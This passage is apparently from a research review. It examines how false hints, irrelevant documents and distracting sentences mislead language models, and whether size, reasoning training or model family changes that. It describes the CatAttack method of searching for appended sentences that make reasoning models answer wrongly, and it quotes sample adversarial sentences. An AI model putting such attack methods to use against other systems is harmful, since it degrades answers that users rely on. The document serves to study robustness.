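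Zhao and colleagues found that a cue can also work by making a wrong option stand out. They lengthened one wrong option with uninformative text, such as a remark about Berlin's vibrant culture in a question about the capital of France. On a general knowledge exam, this lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 60.3 to 36.3 per cent, but GPT-4o's only from 85.2 to 83.3. Lengthening the right option instead raised the scores to 89.0 and 89.7. A description of Berlin is related to the question, but word association alone seems unlikely to explain why longer descriptions made both right and wrong options more attractive. The models may have learned that correct exam options tend to be longer, which would make length a spurious cue, but the study didn't test this.

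Part of the disagreement also arises because some cues are answer-level and others are task-level. Most of these experiments add material that favours a wrong answer, and more closely related material usually does more harm. Misleading instructions show no consistent pattern. T0 differed from ALBERT and the 3-billion-parameter T5 in whether instructions for a task close to natural language inference did more harm than instructions for a distant task. A related instruction may help because following it involves some of the same work as the intended task, whereas a related wrong answer only competes with the right one.

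## Whether size, reasoning training or model family makes the difference

Researchers can usually find out a released model's family and whether it has had reasoning training, a kind of post-training that rewards long worked solutions. For open models, they can also find out the size. If any of these facts predicted which cues mislead a model, researchers would also learn something about the cause, because developers choose the size before pretraining and add reasoning training after it.

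### Larger models and false hints

Samsami, Richter and colleagues (2024), in *Too Big to Fool*, took a smaller and a larger instruction-tuned model from each of four families. They added a false hint, such as "(hint: the correct answer is A)", to questions from ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They counted the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, and measured

relative loss = (accuracy without the hint − accuracy with it) / accuracy without the hint.

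In every family, the larger model lost a smaller share of its accuracy with the hint, averaged over the benchmarks. The table shows percentage accuracy, first without the hint and then with it, on a general exam (MMLU), science questions (SciQ) and logic questions (LogiQA 2).

| Model | MMLU | SciQ | LogiQA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68 → 14 | 97 → 79 | 55 → 29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82 → 58 | 97 → 93 | 71 → 32 |
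| Gemma 2 2B | 42 → 2 | 68 → 34 | 36 → 9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50 → 18 | 93 → 87 | 52 → 4 |
| Phi-3 mini | 70 → 28 | 97 → 90 | 57 → 39 |
| Phi-3 medium | 76 → 41 | 98 → 94 | 63 → 35 |
| Mistral 7B | 60 → 25 | 95 → 73 | 52 → 20 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 68 → 35 | 97 → 90 | 59 → 19 |

On SciQ, both Llama models scored 97 per cent without the hint, so the larger one didn't resist it better just by knowing more of the answers. It may have been surer of them, which would make them harder to change. On LogiQA 2, the larger model lost more of its accuracy than the smaller one in all four families. Llama 70B lost 55 per cent and Llama 8B lost 47 per cent. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the hint cut every model's accuracy to 4 per cent or less. Size seems to help mainly when the model is already sure of its answer.

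A larger model might also resist false hints because the prompt influences it less in general. Samsami and colleagues tested this by giving true hints, and nearly all the models scored above 90 per cent on most benchmarks. They also told the models to choose a wrong answer. On MMLU, this lowered Llama 70B's score from 82 to 18 per cent and Llama 8B's only from 68 to 43, so the larger model was better both at following the instruction and at resisting false hints. Gemma was the exception, as neither size followed the instruction much.

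### Larger models and irrelevant text

Larger models were no better protected against distracting text in prompts in a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to The Decoder's 2025 news report *Irrelevant input causes LLM failures*. In the original paper, *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025) gave 13 models school arithmetic problems from GSM8K and added one of four things: a mass of irrelevant documents, an odd instruction such as to name a colour before every adjective, a few related but unnecessary details, or both the odd instruction and the unnecessary details.

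The irrelevant documents reduced accuracy by far the most, by an average of 56 points across the ten models that received them. They were Wikipedia pages, financial statements and news articles, and they filled up to 90 per cent of each model's context window. The prompt introduced them as context the model might find useful. The table compares this loss with the average loss from the three short additions, for the model families with more than one size.

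| Model | Loss with irrelevant documents | Average loss with short additions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.6 | 15.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 51.7 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.9 | 10.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 83.9 | 8.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3 | 17.9 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 78.6 | 20.2 |

Chatziveroglou and colleagues based their conclusion that size doesn't matter on an average of all four losses, and the first column dominates that average. With the short additions alone, the larger models did better in the Llama family, slightly better in Gemma and slightly worse in Mistral. The test included Llama 3.1 405B, which had the smallest average loss of any open model, so The Decoder is wrong to call Mixtral the largest model tested.

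Long irrelevant documents are also a poor measure of susceptibility to cues. They filled a fixed share of each model's context window, so models with larger windows were given more text. About 30 per cent of the replies never answered the question, and many of these repeated themselves endlessly. Llama 3.1 8B went from solving 42 of 56 problems to answering none, so its reported loss of 75 must be in percentage points, although The Decoder reports the losses as percentages of the problems solved.

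The tests with short additions have problems too. Each model wrote the related details for its own test, so a weak model may have garbled the problem as well as padding it. Each test used a new random sample of 56 problems, and most tests ran only once. If a model's true accuracy is 85 per cent, chance can make its scores on two such samples differ by up to 13 points. Some additions also helped. One model wrongly answered that a man had walked 11 miles, but when it was also told to end every sentence with an exclamation mark, it wrote out its steps and reached the correct answer of 13.

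The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. Samsami and colleagues tested whether a model would accept one false sentence that named an answer, while the largest effect in the study by Chatziveroglou and colleagues comes from burying a question under text that suggests no answer. Kukreja and colleagues had already found that the two kinds of cue can scale differently. In larger Cerebras-GPT models, the boost from false claims shrank while the boost from random words grew. Size also doesn't remove the effect of related words, which Michaelov and colleagues found in every model they tested.

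### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

Research on irrelevant facts in arithmetic goes back to Shi and colleagues' *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), which added irrelevant sentences to GSM8K problems. According to Chatziveroglou and colleagues' summary, a single added sentence could make models fail problems they had solved without it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't prevent this. Giving the model worked examples that also contained irrelevant facts did help, as did sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer. In 2024, *GSM-Symbolic* reported that adding one clause that looked relevant but wasn't reduced performance by up to 65 per cent.

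None of the models in the 2023 study had the reasoning training that became common later. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences that would mislead newer reasoning models on any mathematics problem. Their method, CatAttack, first targeted a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3. GPT-4o added text before or after a problem, and another model checked whether V3 then answered wrongly. With up to 20 attempts per problem, this worked on 574 of the 1,618 problems that V3 had originally solved. The researchers then gave the same 574 altered problems to DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the same lineage, and 114 misled it too.

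This transfer rate of 20 per cent doesn't show that reasoning training removed four-fifths of the weakness, because the search had picked problems that V3 failed on, and almost any other model would have done better on them. Some of the alterations also changed a problem's meaning. When the researchers checked by hand the problems that had misled R1, only 60 per cent still had their original meaning, and R1 was actually wrong on about 80 per cent of those.

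They picked three sentences from the successful attacks that could be added after any problem, and tested them on 225 new problems. The table gives the error rate as a multiple of the rate without an added sentence. The second model is a version of Qwen trained on R1's output.

| Added sentence | R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to save at least a fifth of one's earnings | 1.7 | 1.94 |
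| The fact that cats sleep for most of their lives | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

The abstract reports that the sentence about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but in these figures it seems to have had no effect on R1 and to have raised the other model's error rate by about a quarter. The question about 175 affected R1 most, but it isn't irrelevant in the same way because it suggests a particular number.

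The threefold rise in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. R1's errors went from 1.5 to 4.5 per cent, but the higher figure counts a problem if any of the three sentences led to an error, which gives R1 three chances to fail. If the sentences did nothing and errors were independent, the expected rate would be

1 − (1 − 0.015)<sup>3</sup> = 0.044,

or 4.4 per cent. Errors tend to fall on the same hard problems, so chance would produce somewhat less than this, and the results for single sentences do suggest a real effect. It is a small one, though, since 1.5 per cent of 225 problems is only three or four.

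The sentences also made the models write more. Responses grew to over one and a half times their original length on 28 per cent of problems for R1 and 26 per cent for OpenAI's o1. Some of this is ordinary variation between runs, but it is consistent with *Lost in the Noise*, which found that models reasoned at greater length when distractors resembled the question.

### What reasoning training changes

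In the experiment with irrelevant documents, the early reasoning model o1-preview lost only 3.6 points, while GPT-4o lost 62.5. This is the best result in favour of reasoning training, but the two models may differ in many other ways. The Decoder points out that o1-preview may also have been tuned specially for mathematics problems like these.

A better comparison uses several reasoning models built from the same pretrained model. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) did this with models that answer questions about images in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* They added a true but irrelevant detail to each of 506 images, leaving the right answer unchanged, and had people check every image. Five of their reasoning models derive from Qwen2.5-VL. The last two rows compare an ordinary and a reasoning version of Qwen3-VL.

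| Model | Reasoning training | Accuracy, original image | Accuracy, with distractor | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No | 80.0 | 73.7 | 6.3 |
| MMR1 | Yes | 83.4 | 75.3 | 8.1 |
| MM-Eureka | Yes | 81.6 | 71.9 | 9.7 |
| R1-OneVision | Yes | 71.9 | 61.3 | 10.7 |
| Vision-R1 | Yes | 77.1 | 66.0 | 11.1 |
| OpenVLThinker | Yes | 82.2 | 69.4 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | No | 84.8 | 83.6 | 1.2 |
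| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Yes | 85.0 | 81.0 | 4.0 |

Every reasoning model lost more right answers than its counterpart when an irrelevant detail was added. Blurred or noisy images did not produce this gap. With those images, a reasoning model and its counterpart both kept or both lost the right answer on an average of 91 per cent of questions. The extra losses therefore probably come from how the reasoning models use an irrelevant detail. Sun, Zhan and colleagues found that in wrong answers the models often mentioned the added detail and treated it as evidence.

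The evidence is limited. Five of the six comparisons use the same Qwen2.5-VL result, so if that model did well by luck, all five gaps are too large. The gap for MMR1 is only nine questions. The distractors were in images, and a text model may treat an irrelevant sentence differently. Reasoning training at a large company may have different effects, since GPT-5 lost 3.6 points on this test, compared with 7.5 for GPT-4o.

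*QMFOL* (2026) tests models on written logic problems with up to 20 distracting rules added. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2, all leading models in mid-2026, lost accuracy as the number of rules grew, but less than the other models did. Qwen3.5-27B was better than DeepSeek at the logic itself but less robust, so reasoning ability and resistance to distraction don't always go together. Further tests on Qwen3-32B, the least robust model, showed that the content of the rules caused most of its decline and the extra length very little.

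Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested 16 open models in a similar way. Each problem had a chain of four rules about meaningless names, mixed with up to 128 rules about other names. The models had to say whether the last item in the chain was true. Meaningless names rule out most word associations, so failures are more likely to come from the amount of text.

Neither size nor reasoning training gave a consistent advantage. Two instruction-tuned models with 24 and 27 billion parameters made no errors with 128 distracting rules, and neither did the reasoning models gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B. The 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65 per cent accuracy with 64 rules, while the 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions stayed at 95 per cent or above until there were more than 64 rules. Each condition had only 20 problems, so the smaller differences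 are weak evidence.

The comparison between reasoning and instruction-tuned models is also flawed, because the right answer in this test was always "True". In another test, Islam and colleagues added a rule that contradicted the chain and counted "Indeterminate" as correct. The instruction-tuned models almost never gave that answer and usually still chose "True". Their perfect scores with distracting rules may therefore come partly from a preference for "True". The reasoning models gave "Indeterminate" on 8 to 73 per cent of the contradictory problems, so they at least did not answer "True" regardless of the rules.

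### Searching for an unrelated prompt that works

Batorski and colleagues searched for effective system prompts separately for each of four models, which is one way to find out whether families differ in which text affects them. Qwen3.5-27B wrote 24 prompts about topics such as rituals or secret archives, and the target model answered training questions under each prompt that passed a word filter. Qwen then wrote 24 variations on the five most successful prompts, and the process ran for three rounds with mostly new questions each time. The researchers chose the winning prompt using a separate set of questions and calculated its final score on a third set. The search needed only the models' answers, not access to their internal workings.

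The table gives average percentage accuracy over seven benchmarks. "Best standard" is the best of seven general prompts, such as a request to think step by step. PromptWizard is a program that openly tunes a prompt for each task.

| Model | Best standard | PromptWizard | Unrelated, one per benchmark | Unrelated, one for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8 | 39.6 | 42.7 | 41.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9 | 34.1 | 37.7 | 34.3 |
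| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4 | 58.1 | 57.8 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1 | 68.0 | 73.2 | 73.3 |

PromptWizard is the fairer comparison, because the standard prompts weren't tuned on training questions. Unrelated prompts did about as well as PromptWizard for OLMo and better for the other three models. Only the two larger models did better with unrelated prompts than with the best standard prompt. The largest gain and the largest loss were both in Qwen models, so family alone can't explain the pattern. Batorski and colleagues suggest that the effect grows with a model's capacity, but two sizes of Qwen are weak evidence for that.

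The "unrelated" prompts also had some bearing on how the model should answer. The instructions to the prompt writer asked for text that would "subtly induce a disciplined response style". Another version of the search used prompts that were mostly gibberish, with a little English telling the model to answer directly and in what form. On GPQA, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55 per cent with gibberish, 54 with readable unrelated prompts and 41 with the best standard one. The stories therefore seem to have contributed little, at least on that benchmark, and the remaining instructions may account for most of the improvement. But when the aim was to make the model always choose option A, it did so only 57 per cent of the time with gibberish, compared with nearly 100 per cent with readable prompts.

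Batorski and colleagues report that the prompts transfer poorly between models and benchmarks. They gave the two smallest models the prompts they had found for OLMo. The next table compares the results with those from each model's own unrelated prompt for the same benchmark.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-0.8B, own prompt | With OLMo's prompt | Llama-3.2-1B, own prompt | With OLMo's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
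| GSM8K | 53.2 | 37.8 | 38.7 | 36.5 |
| MATH-500 | 24.7 | 23.7 | 20.7 | 15.3 |
| MedQA | 40.2 | 38.0 | 40.4 | 38.4 |

Four of the six losses are about 2 points or less. Qwen's loss on GSM8K is the only large one, so the evidence that each model needs its own prompt is weak. The two small models had gained nothing over the best standard prompts, so there was little gain to transfer. Exchanging prompts between OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-27B would be more informative.

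Transfer between benchmarks was much worse. With the prompt found for MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, OLMo's score on GSM8K fell from 90 to 14 per cent, and Qwen's was close to zero. Prompts for multiple-choice tests probably included an instruction to end with an option letter, which would be wrong for every arithmetic problem. If so, much of this failure is due to the answer format.

### Rewards that carry no information

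Work on spurious rewards gives stronger evidence for a difference between model families. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on mathematics problems, with rewards that didn't depend on whether the answer was right. Even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by about 21 points, compared with about 29 points for rewards based on correct answers. Spurious rewards mostly failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

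Random rewards can't teach a model mathematics, so Qwen must have gained by making more use of something it could already do. Shao and colleagues point to its habit of reasoning in code, which appeared in about 65 per cent of its answers before the training and over 90 per cent afterwards. They suggest that the habit comes from pretraining and that the other families lack an equally useful one. This resembles the result for opening words, where "Okay" led OLMo to produce worked solutions but no opening worked well for Llama.

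However, a reward isn't a cue in a prompt, and the experiment doesn't test whether Qwen is easier to mislead. It also compares released model families, so it can show that Qwen had the behavior before this training began, but not which feature of Qwen's earlier training produced it.

### Why released models can't isolate pretraining

Suppose one released model follows a cue on 40 per cent of questions and another on 25 per cent. In the simplest case,

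difference = effect of pretraining text + effect of size + effect of architecture + effect of post-training.

The experimenter has only one result, 15 points, from which to estimate four unknown effects. Testing more models helps only if the models' features vary independently, and they usually don't. For example, a developer with more money may train larger models on more text and post-train them more thoroughly. The effects may also depend on one another, since post-training could remove a weakness from a large model but not from a small one.

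Comparing models within a family removes some of these differences, but not all. Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x22B come from the same company, but Mixtral has a different architecture that uses only part of the network for each token. Meta's Llama assistant and Tulu-3 have the same base model but differ because of post-training. Some models don't belong to a single family. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B has Qwen's pretraining but learned to reason from R1's solutions, so a weakness it shares with R1 may come from those solutions, while one it shares with Qwen may come from pretraining.

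Prompts can also confuse comparisons between models. *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026) notes that models resist distraction better when the prompt encourages them to check their references explicitly. If one company's assistant checks its references by default, it will look more robust than a rival that would do equally well when instructed to check.

### What a controlled comparison would hold fixed

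To isolate the effect of the pretraining text, researchers would have to train new models on two different texts while keeping the architecture, size, number of training tokens and learning schedule the same. The models would also need the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Otherwise a cue word might be one token in one model and three in another, which could change how easily a model copies it.

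Adding a second size and a second post-training recipe would show whether the effect depends on either. With two texts, two sizes and three random seeds, this takes 12 pretraining runs. Each base model would then be post-trained in two versions that differ only in whether they include reasoning training. The effect of the text is the difference in caving rate between models that differ only in their text, averaged over the seeds. If this effect were 12 points in the small models and 3 in the large ones, the larger size would have reduced the influence of pretraining. Several seeds are necessary because two runs on identical data can differ noticeably on narrow measures, as happened with the Pythia models.

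The tests would have to make the usual corrections for accuracy and answer form, and also give every model the same cues at a fixed length, rather than scaling them to a fixed share of each model's context window.

No public family offers all of this, but some offer parts of it. Pythia and K2-Horizon each use the same pretraining text across model sizes, so they can isolate the effect of size better than Llama or Gemma can. The Qwen2.5-VL comparison keeps pretraining fixed and varies reasoning training. For test material, *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) builds arithmetic problems from diagrams of their steps, so researchers can control how much irrelevant material each problem contains. It tested six models but, because of limited computing power, ran its training experiments only on Llama-3.2-1B. Repeating those experiments on models of the same size and architecture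 but with different pretraining text would show whether the same training makes them equally resistant to irrelevant material.
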